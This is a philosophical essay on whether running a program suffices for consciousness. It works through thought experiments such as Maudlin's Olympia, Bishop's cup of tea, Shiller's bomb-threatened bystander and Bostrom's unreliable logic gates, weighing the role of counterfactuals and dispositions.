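Philosophers began asking what a machine would have done with other inputs because matching what a machine actually does proved too easy. Putnam did this with a rock, using a labelling method that works on anything that never returns to exactly the same physical condition.

We can pair most objects' states with a program's states only for a limited time. A car's six-digit odometer shows a million different readings before it returns to 000000, so we can pair its readings with the states of any program that runs for up to a million steps. At the next step, the odometer shows 000000 again. We have already paired that reading with the program's first state, but the program may now be in a different one.

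But the finite stretch doesn't have to be the program's whole run. We could match any single hour of a computer that will run forever. So the method is no more of a problem for the computer with the bomb than for the one without.

### A cup of tea

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) extends Putnam's method to programs that take input by considering only a finite period. His example is a machine Turing described, in which a wheel makes a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp comes on in one of the wheel's three positions. The rules have to cover each position with the brake on and with the brake off. But if we know that the brake will be off for the next seven seconds, we don't need half of the rules, because the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. Once we know any program's input for a finite time, we can do the same by dropping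 the unused branches and writing out each loop as a series of separate steps.

Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, uses a cup of tea to argue that running a program is never enough for experience. Suppose a robot feels happy for a minute while its program runs on a certain input. The tea also passes through a series of physical conditions during a minute, and we can label each one with the corresponding state of the robot. If the robot is happy merely because it goes through those states in that order, then the tea is happy too, and so is every other object. Bishop finds this too implausible to accept, so he rejects the assumption that leads to it.

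One complaint about this method is that we can label the tea only after seeing what the robot did. Bishop answers that we could run the robot twice, from the same starting state and with the same input. We would then know the input before the second run and could prepare the labels in advance. The robot would go through the same states both times, so our knowledge shouldn't affect its experience. This answers the complaint about timing, but the labels still come from the robot and not from anything in the tea.

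The tea lacks the counterfactual robustness that Chalmers requires, because asking the robot a different question would not have affected the tea. Chalmers also worked out what it would take to meet this requirement by labelling alone. If a program's states have three parts, each part of the imitation has to record what all three parts were doing at the previous step, so the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times longer than at the start. An imitation of a brain, which has billions of parts, would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second.

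Bishop's tea avoids this growth because it matches only one run. The computer scientist Peter Fletcher objected that one run isn't enough, because a machine recognises a word in a language only if it also deals correctly with other words. Bishop accepts this about recognition but sees no reason to think that feeling something works the same way. That seems right as far as it goes, since recognition is an ability to deal with a range of inputs, while a toothache is an event at a particular time.

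### Deleting the unused branches

Bishop's main argument against Chalmers concerns a robot whose camera points at a red square. The robot keeps reporting the colour, and we suppose that it has a vivid experience of red. An engineer then deletes, one by one, the branches of its program that it doesn't take with this input, until the program is a single line of states with no alternatives. If the final robot has no experience because it would not go through the right states given other inputs, the experience must have faded or vanished along the way, even though the engineer only deleted instructions that the robot never reached.

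The argument resembles Chalmers's own case of a surgeon who replaces neurons with chips. According to Bishop, Chalmers replied that the cases differ because the final robot is insensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by supposing that a camera fault leaves the image of the red square permanently in the original robot's memory. The robot would then report red whatever was in front of it, but it would still be running the same program on the same numbers. Bishop therefore thinks its experience would be the same, perhaps as a kind of hallucination.

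But the broken camera cuts off only one source of input. The robot's program would still respond correctly if different numbers entered its memory. Chalmers says similarly that in people who can't see, hear or move, parts of the brain still respond to one another in complex ways. The final robot has no such sensitivity in any of its parts.

A defender of counterfactuals can add that the deletions gradually destroy the robot's beliefs. A machine that would say "red" in front of a green square arguably doesn't believe that it sees red. The surgeon's patient keeps her beliefs, so she would be badly mistaken about her experience if it changed, whereas the final robot can't be mistaken if it has no beliefs.

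This makes the loss of experience less absurd, but it doesn't explain why any deletion should cause it. When Psy-Kosh imagined merging small lookup tables until one table replaced a whole brain, each merger changed what happened inside the head. In Bishop's case, the same events occur at every stage.

Even if Bishop is right about the deletions, the final robot differs from a cup of tea because its states still produce one another through its own circuits. Someone could hold that experience depends on those actual causal relations, which the tea lacks. They could then agree that counterfactuals can't matter, and still not have to conclude that the tea is happy.

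### Maudlin's water troughs

Thirteen years before Bishop's paper, Maudlin had designed a machine to separate what happens in a run from what would have happened otherwise. He asks how little a machine could do while still running a program that produces, say, a toothache. He argues that the following three claims can't all be true:

- Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it.
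- Any machine that goes through a certain series of steps in a certain program has a toothache while it does so.
- No machine has a toothache unless it is carrying out a non-trivial computation.

Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara, which already runs the program. It can be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork. Its tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0, and Klara reads, fills and empties them as the program requires.

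Next, Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the run that produces the toothache. If she returns to a trough, he puts a second one further along the row and joins the two with a pipe, so they always hold the same symbol. Klara now only has to move steadily to the right.

A much simpler machine can make the same changes to the troughs. An arm with a hose travels along the row, filling some troughs and knocking the drain plugs out of others. It would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin says the arm alone computes nothing of interest, so by the third claim it has no toothache.

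Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and holds it at the water level that the run requires. A catch releases the float as the arm arrives, and the float stays still if the level is right. Otherwise it moves and pulls a chain, which removes a block of wood from the gears of a spare copy of Klara. Each spare is frozen in the state that the program should have reached at that point, so it can take over with the correct response while another chain stops the arm. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. Olympia would respond correctly to any contents of the troughs, so it runs the program, and by the second claim it has a toothache.

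But in this run every trough contains what it should, so no float moves, no chain tightens and no spare turns a gear. The only activity is the arm's movement and the release of the catches, which would be the same if someone disconnected the spares. The first claim implies that disconnecting them makes no difference to the toothache, but the other two imply that it does.

The burglar alarm provides a smaller example of the same thing. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, it went to Warned, Ringing, Warned and Ringing. An engineer could build a music-box drum that sets those four states in order and ignores the sensor. The drum's states would be correct for only one of the 16 possible series of four inputs. She then adds a spare alarm for each step, held in the state that the run has reached, and a fifth to take over after the run. An unexpected reading stops the drum and releases the right spare.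 The machine would now respond correctly to all 16 series. If she then puts a wedge in each spare to block it, the machine's states would again be correct for only one series, even though the wedges touch no moving parts when the inputs are as expected.

Olympia is built around a finite run. Maudlin has to know the run before he can arrange the troughs, and he needs a spare copy of Klara for every step. But Olympia has no step limit, because when the arm reaches the end of the row, it starts the last copy, which carries on with the program.

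Maudlin gives two versions in which the change is very small. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the teeth of each spare's gears. It touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if they began to turn. In the second, the chains slowly rust until they would break if a float pulled them. On the view he attacks, Olympia's toothache ends the moment the chains become too weak, although nothing pulls them and nothing in the moving parts changes.

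Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue that a change in the counterfactuals need not change the physical activity. If we remove a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons. Removing the pins changes where a harder push would have sent the ball, but it doesn't change any event in the actual run.

He also applies the argument to brains. Suppose a scanner records every neuron firing in someone's brain during two periods, and the recordings match exactly. Between the periods, a connection that played no part in either is severed. Anyone who thinks experience depends on counterfactuals has to allow that the person might have been conscious in the first period and unconscious in the second.

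### Replies to Maudlin

Some critics deny that Olympia runs the program. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. The water does not affect what the arm does, so Olympia fails this test with or without her spares. On this view, Olympia never had a toothache for the wedges to affect.

This reply preserves the idea that running a program could be enough for experience, but only by adding a requirement about actual causes. A machine can now get the counterfactuals right without running the program. An engineer might get round this requirement by having each float, when the water level is right, lift a gate that lets the arm move on. The water would then help to cause every movement, but the spares would be as idle as before and she could still wedge them.

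Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, says that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. In the burglar alarm, the algorithm is the set of six rules, while the computations in our run are four particular transitions. Someone could use this distinction to argue that experience depends on the transitions and that the wedges affect only which rules describe the machine. The counterfactuals would then help us identify the program but would not help produce the experience.

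Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* describes the conflict as one between activity and structure. Consciousness seems to depend on what a system is doing, but whether it computes seems to depend on how it is built, including the parts that do nothing. Klein argues that a theory of implementation based on dispositions removes the conflict. This approach is attractive because a disposition can be active during a run, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile. A theory could then count the active dispositions and ignore the spare copies of Klara.

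A more direct reply is to give up Maudlin's first claim and accept that idle parts matter. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* rejects Bishop's argument that this would be incompatible with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. According to the paper, Bishop worries that two states could then differ in experience when they differ only in counterfactuals, which aren't physical. But a wedge and a severed connection are both physical, so Maudlin's cases don't threaten physicalism. They cast doubt on whether a physical difference can matter to an experience when it has no effect on anything that happens during it.

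Maudlin thinks this last reply creates a problem for people who believe computers can be conscious. Their arguments about replacing neurons with chips assume that only the pattern of activity matters. If an untouched piece of metal can end a toothache, the same activity no longer guarantees the same experience, and nobody can be sure what replacing all the neurons would do. Chalmers relies on both the argument about chips and the appeal to counterfactuals. In his paper on rocks, he calls Maudlin's questions very interesting but leaves them for another time.

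Maudlin thinks the right computational structure may still be necessary for consciousness, provided that the activity itself supports the counterfactuals. In Olympia, the arm carries out the activity, but the spares support the counterfactuals. In the computer with the timed bomb, the same working circuits do both, so his argument gives no reason to doubt that the computer is conscious.

### A trap that never goes off

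A bomb outside a machine can block its responses to other inputs, as the wedges do from inside. Suppose someone can predict everything a woman will do in her flat this evening. He hides cameras there and connects them to a bomb that will go off at once if she departs from the prediction. As predicted, she makes soup, burns her tongue on it and goes to bed. But if the phone had rung unexpectedly, she would have reached for it and died. The observer in Pruss's example sets the same kind of trap for a computer.

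The trap and the timed bomb remove different counterfactuals, as the burglar alarm example shows. In every row of this table, the alarm receives the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 and goes through its usual four states.

| Version of the alarm | Series of four inputs it would handle correctly | Can it continue after step 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 16 | Yes |
| Ordinary alarm with a bomb timed for the end of step 4 | 16 | No |
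| Ordinary alarm in a trap | 1 | Yes, while the inputs match the prediction |
| Drum with working spares | 16 | Yes |
| Drum with wedged spares | 1 | No |

The timed bomb cuts every possible history short at the same step and leaves all the branches before it. The trap removes every branch except one, starting immediately, but that branch can go on for as long as the prediction does. The woman could live to ninety in her flat. So a machine with very little time left can have all its present counterfactuals, and one with no step limit can have hardly any. (Shiller's bomb, which could go off by chance at any moment, is different again.)

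Anyone who thinks experience requires counterfactual robustness has to say whether the woman's tongue hurts. If it doesn't, her pain would presumably start when the cameras' batteries ran out, without her noticing any change. It is much more plausible that her tongue hurts and that the trap is irrelevant because it does nothing to her brain. Chalmers allows for this by leaving open whether to set aside extraordinary circumstances in a system's surroundings.

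The wedges are harder to dismiss because they are inside the machine. But they don't touch anything either, and we could draw the machine's boundary to exclude them. We could also hide the detector and the explosive inside the woman's skull without disturbing any neurons. It would be strange if her pain depended on whether they were inside or outside her skull.

A weaker requirement avoids some of this trouble. The system need only respond correctly to other inputs in some possible surroundings, without being altered itself. The woman and the computer with the timed bomb meet this requirement. The tea does not, because somebody would have to rebuild it to make it respond as the robot does. This version of the counterfactual view gives believable answers about bombs, but it still implies that idle parts inside the system can matter to whether it is conscious.

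### Idle neurons, or pain in the walls

Suppose that while someone is being tortured, a few neurons that weren't going to fire disappear from her brain for a second. Her other neurons fire exactly as they would have, and she goes on screaming. If experience depends on what the missing neurons would have done in other circumstances, her pain might stop for that second. Most of us would find this hard to believe, so it seems that only the neurons that fire, and the signals between them, can matter to her experience.

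That conclusion raises another problem. If only the pattern of events and signals matters, and neurons have no special status, the same pattern might occur elsewhere. A human brain has fewer than 100 billion neurons, and they rarely fire more than a thousand times a second, so a second of agony involves at most 10^14 firings. A litre of water contains more than 10^25 atoms, all pushing and pulling on one another. A wall also contains so many atoms that some of them might happen to interact in the same pattern as a brain in pain.

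If we require counterfactual robustness, we can deny that walls feel pain, but we have to accept that removing idle neurons might stop the torture victim's pain. If we drop the requirement, the neurons no longer matter, but we have to worry that walls feel pain. Klein (2019) notes an important relationship between Maudlin's argument and arguments that any sufficiently complex object implements a computation. This choice is one way they are connected, since Putnam's rock is a reason to adopt the requirement and Olympia is a reason to drop it.

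The worry about walls may be exaggerated. It is easy to find 10^14 events in a wall, but they also have to cause one another in the right way. A typical neuron has thousands of connections, and atoms constantly receive pushes that correspond to nothing in the brain. If we have to pick the atoms one by one from an enormous list, much of the pattern may come from our choices and not from the wall. Still, there is no agreed rule that excludes every artificial selection while admitting silicon brains and unfamiliar animals.

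Idle neurons may also matter to consciousness, since a silent neuron is still part of the brain and staying silent is one of the things a neuron can do. Under integrated information theory, removing a silent neuron can change φ even if the rest of the brain's activity stays the same.

An empty space would have had the same effect on the neighbouring cells as the silent neuron did. But we could apply the same reasoning to a brain in which each neuron exists only while it is receiving or sending a signal that matters. At any instant, most of this brain is missing, but the signals still pass as usual, so anyone who thinks idle neurons are irrelevant should say that it feels what an ordinary brain would. That is far less obvious than the original claim about a few missing neurons, which suggests that we may be confident in the original claim partly because the change was so small.

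### Sam's grimace

In *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, Bartlett tries to show, without relying only on intuition, that idle parts don't matter. He argues against the functionalist claim that a state can't be a pain unless it is disposed to have certain effects, such as making the person plan how to get relief.

He builds on a case by the philosopher Michael Antony. Sam is in pain because a certain region of his brain is active. A signal is on its way from there to the region that plans actions. When the signal is halfway along, some imaginary device disables the planning region, which hasn't yet begun to respond. The activity in the pain region can no longer lead to a plan to fetch aspirin. If pain must be able to lead to such plans, Sam has stopped being in pain, even though nothing has changed in the pain region itself. (The brain doesn't really have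 one region for pain and another for planning, but the argument needs only two sets of areas that can send signals to each other.)

A functionalist might reply that the pain region keeps its disposition, just as a vase packed in bubble wrap is still fragile. Antony thinks this makes dispositions too easy to have. The temperature of a coffee cup would also cause someone to plan a trip to the medicine cabinet if we wired the cup to the right equipment, so the cup's temperature could count as a pain. To avoid this, functionalists usually say that a pain consists of a core activity together with other parts that are ready to respond, and disabling the planning region removes one of those parts.

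Antony simply found it obvious that tampering with an inactive region couldn't affect what Sam feels. Bartlett regards this as a stalemate, since functionalists have a principled reason to disagree. His own argument starts from the fact that Sam is grimacing:

1. Disabling the planning region can't immediately stop the grimace, because that region plays no part in causing it.
2. If Sam's pain ended, he would very likely stop grimacing immediately.
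3. So disabling the planning region doesn't end his pain.

Bartlett illustrates the first premise with a car. A car can brake only if its wheels can slow down, but a switch under the pedal turns on the brake lights, so they would light up even if someone had removed the wheels. The second premise rests on the general principle that a change in an experience you are paying attention to immediately changes how you are disposed to think, feel or act. Sam does lose one disposition, since he can't plan any more. But that loss supposedly ends his pain, so it can't also be an effect of the pain's ending.

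The functionalist could say that the grimace now has a different cause, a painless state that Bartlett calls "schmain". Bartlett thinks this is a remarkably bold prediction, because it implies that we could disable the planning region in hundreds of people and end the pain of every one, while they all kept grimacing. Something similar would have to hold for other experiences and other ways of showing them, so Sam might even keep telling us that it hurts.

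But the functionalist has a less mysterious explanation for the grimace. The same activity in the pain region drives Sam's face before and after the device takes effect, so he keeps grimacing. Our evidence for the second premise comes from ordinary cases, in which pain ends because that activity stops. This reply weakens Bartlett's argument, but it doesn't explain why the activity should stop hurting when a region that hasn't yet done anything becomes unable to respond.

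Bartlett concludes that an experience doesn't need a particular functional role. This is also compatible with the assumption that running some program is enough for consciousness, which Maudlin rejects. Bartlett and Maudlin could both be right, or only one of them could be.

A timed bomb could put Sam in a similar position just before it goes off. Suppose the signal needs a fiftieth of a second to reach the planning region and the bomb will explode in a hundredth of a second. His pain can no longer lead to a plan, although the planning region is still intact. A functionalist who thinks the disabling device ends Sam's pain must either say that the pain also ends a fraction of a second before the explosion or treat the bomb as an outside obstacle, like the trap in the flat. If Bartlett is right, Sam's pain can continue until the bomb destroys the region producing it.

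## A person beside a bomb that could go off at any moment

A timed bomb doesn't affect any transition before the time it is set for. In "Bomb Threats for Functionalists", the philosopher Derek Shiller describes a bomb that threatens every transition from the start. An ordinary person stands next to a very sensitive bomb that has a high chance of going off in every millisecond. If it went off, it would vaporise her whole brain, but by luck it never does. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* quotes the case in full.

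The bystander seems to be conscious, and if she knows about the bomb she is probably terrified. But functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's states lead to one another, including which state is likely to come next. At every moment, the bystander is likely to be vaporised next. Shiller asks functionalists to explain in their own terms why she is conscious anyway.

Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, describes how a functionalist might write down a mind's organisation as a long list of claims. The claims are like the burglar alarm's six rules, but they cover many parts at once, and some could give probabilities instead of certainties.

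Suppose we put the alarm next to a bomb with a 90% chance of going off at each step. The rule "Quiet with input 1 leads to Warned" then works only one time in ten, because the other nine times the bomb destroys the alarm first. The other five rules are just as unreliable. The alarm has one chance in 10,000 of surviving four steps. If a person faced the same odds every millisecond, her chance of surviving one second would be 10^-1000.

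Shiller adds that tiny vibrations in the air affect whether the bomb goes off. The bomb didn't explode in a quiet room, but we can't infer that it wouldn't have exploded if the phone had rung, because the ringing would have moved the air and probably set it off. Without this detail, a functionalist could take it as settled that the bomb wasn't going to explode, and say that the bystander would have answered the phone if it had rung. Similarly, if you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, it's natural to say that you would have won, because your bet wouldn't have affected the coin.

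Shiller's bomb affects the probabilities and the counterfactuals at every moment, while a timed bomb affects neither until just before the end. A functionalist who can explain why the bystander is conscious should therefore be able to explain the timed bomb case too, but the reverse may not be true.

### Ways to leave the bomb out

The simplest answer is to ignore every force that comes from outside the brain. Shiller objects that brains depend on outside forces, such as pressure. In a vacuum, the water in the bystander's tissues would start to boil. Fisher (2007) points out in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head* that a human brain also needs oxygen-rich blood without hallucinogens in it, and can't function under too much gravity or radiation. A functionalist who counts air pressure but not the bomb needs a reason for treating them differently.

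The obvious reason is that air pressure is normal and the bomb isn't. Shiller replies that what counts as normal depends on things that shouldn't matter. If "normal" means what happens to most people, or what happened to our ancestors, then whether an atom-for-atom duplicate of you is conscious could depend on events in distant places long ago. In his 2023 paper, Shiller raises a similar worry about a copy of your brain that forms by chance in empty space, matching your brain as it is while you enjoy a slice of apple pie. If experience requires states that get their meaning from their history or surroundings, the copy isn't enjoying anything.

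Koons and Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, object to the evolutionary definition in particular. Suppose that one of our distant ancestors, whom they call Sim, was the first animal born with the neural structures responsible for consciousness. On the usual evolutionary account, a structure has a normal function only after it has helped earlier generations to survive and reproduce. Sim's brain had no such past, so on this account Sim felt nothing, but Sim's children, who had the same structures and behaved in much the same way, were conscious.

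They also imagine a planet like ours where every animal that is about to die vanishes to a distant region, leaving a fake corpse behind. Nothing in that region can affect the planet. Aliens there can either let the animals die or rescue them all and help them and their descendants breed forever. If the aliens rescue every animal, no trait has ever helped one animal outlast another, so there has been no natural selection. According to the evolutionary account, there would then be no minds on the planet. The aliens' choice would therefore determine whether anyone on the planet was conscious, even though the aliens could not affect the planet.

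Koons and Pruss consider defining the normal behaviour of a system by what most systems of its type do. They reply that this is circular, because the functionalist's list of claims was supposed to determine which type a system belongs to. The definition also fails for a mind that is the only one of its kind. Their own solution, which comes from Aristotle, is that a thing's nature gives it powers, and it behaves normally when it does what those powers are for. This gives the right result for the bystander, since the bomb doesn't change her nature. But they accept that the resulting theory isn't physicalist, which most functionalists will regard as a large concession to make to solve the bomb problem.

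A reader who commented under *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* suggested looking for the footprint that evolution has left in the body. Our brains evolved in air that is mostly nitrogen, but they would probably work just as well if helium replaced the nitrogen, because they only need that gas to be inert. In principle, we could learn this by studying a brain without knowing its ancestry, and an exact duplicate would have the same footprint. This is a promising reply to the worry about distant events, but a thing's structure may not determine which forces it is made for. A lump of iron, for example, can withstand many kinds of pushes, and it would be arbitrary to call some of them normal.

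A functionalist could instead ignore only the forces that would destroy the brain. Shiller replies with the example of a chance device that is very likely, at every moment, to send magnetic pulses into your visual cortex and disrupt what you see, but by luck stays off. The pulses would do no lasting damage, so the functionalist could not ignore them as destructive. If "destructive" just means "preventing the brain from working normally", the functionalist again has to say what is normal.

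Another answer is to hold fixed the forces that actually act on the brain. When we ask what the bystander's brain would have done in a different state, we keep the air pressure as it was and don't add a blast. Shiller objects that some systems work only because the forces on them vary. The burglar alarm needs movement in the room to affect its sensor, so if we hold the forces on the sensor fixed, we can't ask how it would have responded to a different input.

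The functionalist could make an exception for inputs, but other outside forces vary too. For example, blood flow increases in the busy regions of a brain, so if the bystander had been humming a tune instead of counting the seconds, the extra blood would have gone elsewhere. If we hold the actual blood flow fixed, we are asking what her brain would have done with the extra blood in the wrong regions. Making an exception for blood flow as well might work, but then we need a rule that allows exceptions for blood flow but not for bombs.

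### Shorter intervals, and the chance of surviving

The same reader asked why we should care about milliseconds. If the bomb has a 90% chance of going off within a millisecond, it has only about a 0.23% chance of going off within a microsecond. Over shorter intervals, the chance of an explosion shrinks towards zero. The normal changes in the brain get smaller too, but they continue in the usual direction. So we can describe the bystander's brain by the rates at which it normally changes, plus a separate rate for the risk of an explosion. Everyone has some risk of dying at any moment, so she differs from the rest of us only in how high that risk is.

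This method neatly separates the bomb from the brain, but consciousness may not depend on what happens in a microsecond. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and functionalists usually have in mind the transitions in which one neuron affects another. In the time such a transition takes, the bomb will most likely blow up the bystander. The method is also harder to apply to a computer, because a program specifies a sequence of states but not what happens between them.

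We can avoid both problems by asking which state comes next if the system survives. An alarm that is in Quiet, receives input 1 and survives always goes to Warned. The other five rules also hold again under this condition, however high the risk of an explosion.

Koons and Pruss answer this proposal with a case adapted from Harry Frankfurt's work on free will. A manipulator has a script for someone's brain states. If she were about to depart from it, he would interfere with her brain to stop her, and if she somehow departed by a step anyway, he would push her back. She happens to follow the script on her own, so he never intervenes. Adding "if she survives" makes no difference, because she would survive whatever happened. Whatever state she had been in, her next state would still have been the one in the script.

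They think it obvious that an inactive manipulator can't take away her mind. They add that the manipulator could be inside her head, since an odd disorder might cause the part of her brain that processes sound to monitor the rest and interfere in the same way. The survival condition therefore deals with Shiller's bomb, but a functionalist needs another answer to threats that would change a brain without destroying it.

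### Does the bomb take away an ability?

The remaining answer is that the bystander keeps all her dispositions, even though the bomb makes her very unlikely to go on exercising them. Whether this answer works depends on what it takes to lose a disposition.

An older view is that a disposition is nothing more than a conditional. Calling a glass fragile, for example, just means that it would break if somebody struck it. The philosopher C. B. Martin showed the problem with this view by imagining a device attached to an electric wire. A wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. Martin's device detects when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, even though no current would flow if a conductor did. David Lewis gave the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and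 would cast a spell to make it stop being fragile as soon as anyone struck it. The glass is fragile now, although it wouldn't break if struck.

Philosophers call such dispositions "finkish". Lewis revised the definition to allow for them. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that would help cause the response if the thing kept that property for long enough after the test began. The glass meets this definition because its structure would let it shatter if the sorcerer left that structure alone. The bystander meets it too, because she would reach for the phone if it rang and her brain kept its present structure for another second. The bomb would prevent this only by destroying that structure, and under the definition we suppose that the structure remains.

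The bubble-wrapped vase from the discussion of Sam is a different case. The wrapping doesn't change the vase's structure, so the vase could fall off a table with that structure intact and still not break. We still want to call the vase fragile, but Lewis's condition doesn't help here. A functionalist has to say separately that the wrapping keeps the vase from showing its fragility but doesn't remove that fragility. The manipulator could rewire the woman's neurons just before they did something unscripted, as the sorcerer would change the glass, or he could leave the neurons alone and overpower their signals, which would be more like wrapping the vase.

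A bomb is closer to the sorcerer than to bubble wrap, because it would destroy the structure that the disposition depends on. But the sorcerer acts only when somebody tests the glass, whereas Shiller's bomb is also likely to go off when nobody is testing anything. We wouldn't normally say that this kind of danger removes an ability. A pianist on a stage with a faulty trapdoor may well fall through it and lose the chance to finish the piece, but she is as able to play the piano as she was at home.

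The answer is even clearer for the timed bomb, which doesn't prevent the computer from using its abilities before step N. The computer has the ability to complete a task that takes more than N steps, but not the time. Lewis's definition also supports the earlier contrast with the hour-long lookup table, which has no internal property that could produce a reply in the second hour.

Shiller doubts that there is always a fact about whether something removes a disposition or only stops it from showing. His example is whether a particular person is disposed to anger quickly. Suppose a man takes a pill every morning that keeps him calm. We could call him a calm man or an irritable man on medication, and it's hard to see what would make one description correct. Shiller thinks we group counterfactuals in ways that suit our purposes. If consciousness depended on dispositions like this, there might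 be no fact about who is conscious.

According to *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, functionalists could rely on dispositions that are more clear-cut than a quick temper or accept that it is sometimes indeterminate whether a system is conscious. The bystander doesn't seem to be a borderline case, because the bomb hasn't changed anything in her brain, whereas the pill changes the man's body chemistry all day.

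Shiller also objects that this answer needs a theory of when a disposition disappears, and that finding such a theory is the original problem in a new form. The commentary agrees that more work is needed but sees little reason to think it will fail. It suggests that the only dispositions that matter to consciousness are those that depend on a system's internal features.

This suggestion must not make dispositions too easy to have. Michael Antony warned that if we can imagine any connections we like, the temperature of a coffee cup will count as a pain. But a functionalist can require all the relevant parts to be present, connected and in working order, and then ignore dangers to them. The bystander's planning region works, while Sam's no longer does and the coffee cup has none.

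### Two identical heads

Fisher gives a reason to doubt that a brain's internal features determine what it is disposed to do. He imagines a planet called Pulse World, which a spinning star hits with a pulse of radiation a hundred times a second. The pulses would disrupt a human brain so badly that the person would rave. The inhabitants, Pulselings, have brains much like ours, but they evolved to use the pulses. They build motorways and study philosophy, but one who came to Earth would rave without the pulses.

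Paula, a Pulseling, is driving along a motorway, surprised that her exit has come so soon and enjoying the wind in her tentacles. Edna, a human, is playing the saxophone in front of an audience and worrying that it will squeak. For a moment between two pulses, everything in Paula's head is exactly like everything in Edna's. Fisher thinks their experiences are still quite different. If so, what is in someone's head at a given moment doesn't determine what they are experiencing.

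Fisher explains how one brain could be suited to two such different lives. Suppose one of Edna's neurons fires only when it gets strong signals from both of its neighbours. A pulse that stimulated it further would make it fire on a signal from either one. A sufficiently complicated pulse could change each neuron's job in a different way, so that the whole brain controlled a body with tentacles. The laws of physics might not allow such a pulse, but Fisher needs only a coherent example. The change would be easier to make in a silicon brain that had two sets of pathways and radio receivers to switch between them.

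Fisher concludes that every brain needs the right support from its surroundings, and that the same brain would do a completely different job in other surroundings. This is awkward for anyone who wants to count only internal dispositions, because what Edna's brain would do without outside interference depends on whether the absence of a pulse counts as interference.

He considers two ways to tell Edna and Paula apart. We could include enough of a brain's present surroundings to determine what it is likely to do next, or enough of its past to determine what is normal for it. He prefers the past because of what he calls the principle of mental inertia, which says that changes outside a creature's head don't significantly change the course of its mental states until they affect what is inside. By this principle, if someone moved both brains into identical vats between two pulses, Paula would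 still have the experiences of a driver and Edna those of a saxophonist. Their brains and surroundings would then be the same, so only their histories could explain the difference.

Mental inertia answers Shiller's problem directly: a bomb beside someone doesn't change her experience until it explodes, because until then it doesn't affect the inside of her head. The same is true of a timed bomb. Mental inertia is also close to the premise we used to compare the two computers, which allowed experience to depend on the past but not on the future. Fisher notes that if experience also depended on the brain's surroundings, it could be changed by things that had not yet affected the brain, such as an approaching pulse.

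But an appeal to history raises the cases of Sim and the chance copy of your brain again. Bartlett also points out that if biological history gives Sam's pain region its role, the region might keep that role after someone cut it out of his head, put it in a jar and stimulated it. Functionalists usually find it absurd that the jar would then contain a pain.

We may need only a fraction of a second of history to explain the case of Edna and Paula. Their heads match for less than a hundredth of a second. Over a slightly longer stretch, the pulses have helped move Paula's brain from state to state, while Edna's has followed a different course without them. If an experience takes longer than the gap between two pulses, Edna and Paula could differ because different things are happening in their heads. Fisher thinks other cases of this sort would require more history.

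### Bombs in the synapses, and parts that work by luck

Shiller also describes someone with bombs inside the brain, a tiny one at each synapse, where one neuron passes signals to another. In every millisecond each bomb has a high chance of going off, and a single explosion would vaporise the whole brain, but none ever goes off. If we ignore only outside forces, we still have to include these bombs, and the brain's internal features then make vapour its most likely next state.

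A functionalist can reply that the bombs are inside the skull but aren't part of the system, because the neurons work without them and removing them wouldn't change the person's thoughts. But suppose the chemicals that carry signals across the synapses were explosive. A description of the system would have to include them, because the brain would stop working without them.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) discusses a similar distinction in computers with unreliable parts. He assumes, as we have, that some program would be conscious. One of his examples is an AND-gate, which should output 1 when both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. His gate follows this rule 95% of the time and picks its output at random the rest of the time. A computer built from such gates will usually go wrong, but it will occasionally go through all the right states by chance.

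In one version, each gate has a reliable core and a chance device that can switch the core off. During a lucky run, none of the devices comes on. Bostrom applies Klein's theory that implementation depends on dispositions and concludes that the computer really runs the program, because its parts had the right dispositions and those dispositions were at work throughout the run.

In another version, some of the devices come on, and their random outputs happen to be right. Bostrom concludes that this computer only mimics the program, because some of the dispositions were switched off. Suppose the program uses a gate 100 times and a random output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that no device comes on is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chance that all 100 outputs are right is 0.975^100, or about 8%. So if all 100 outputs are right, the odds are about twelve to one that at least one of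 them was random.

The person beside the bomb and the person with bombs in her synapses are both like the computer whose devices never came on. Each has a working brain and faces a separate danger that never materialises. By Bostrom's reasoning, both brains are carrying out their usual computations.

The brain with explosive chemicals is more like Bostrom's third version, in which the gates have no reliable core. Each gate has, say, a 99% chance of giving the right output. Bostrom imagines a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, ending with one whose gates produce outputs unrelated to their inputs. All the computers happen to go through the right states. The first has a full experience and the last has none. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. It also can't disappear part by part, because every part of it depends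 on equally unreliable gates.

Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience decreases while its quality stays the same, so a computer might have 0.85 of a stream of experience. He compares this with two people in exactly the same pain. If one person's pain stops, there is less pain than before, but the other person's pain feels no different. A fall from 1 to 0.3 in a single computer would be the same kind of reduction. He also mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer runs the program, though he thinks fractions could make the idea more precise.

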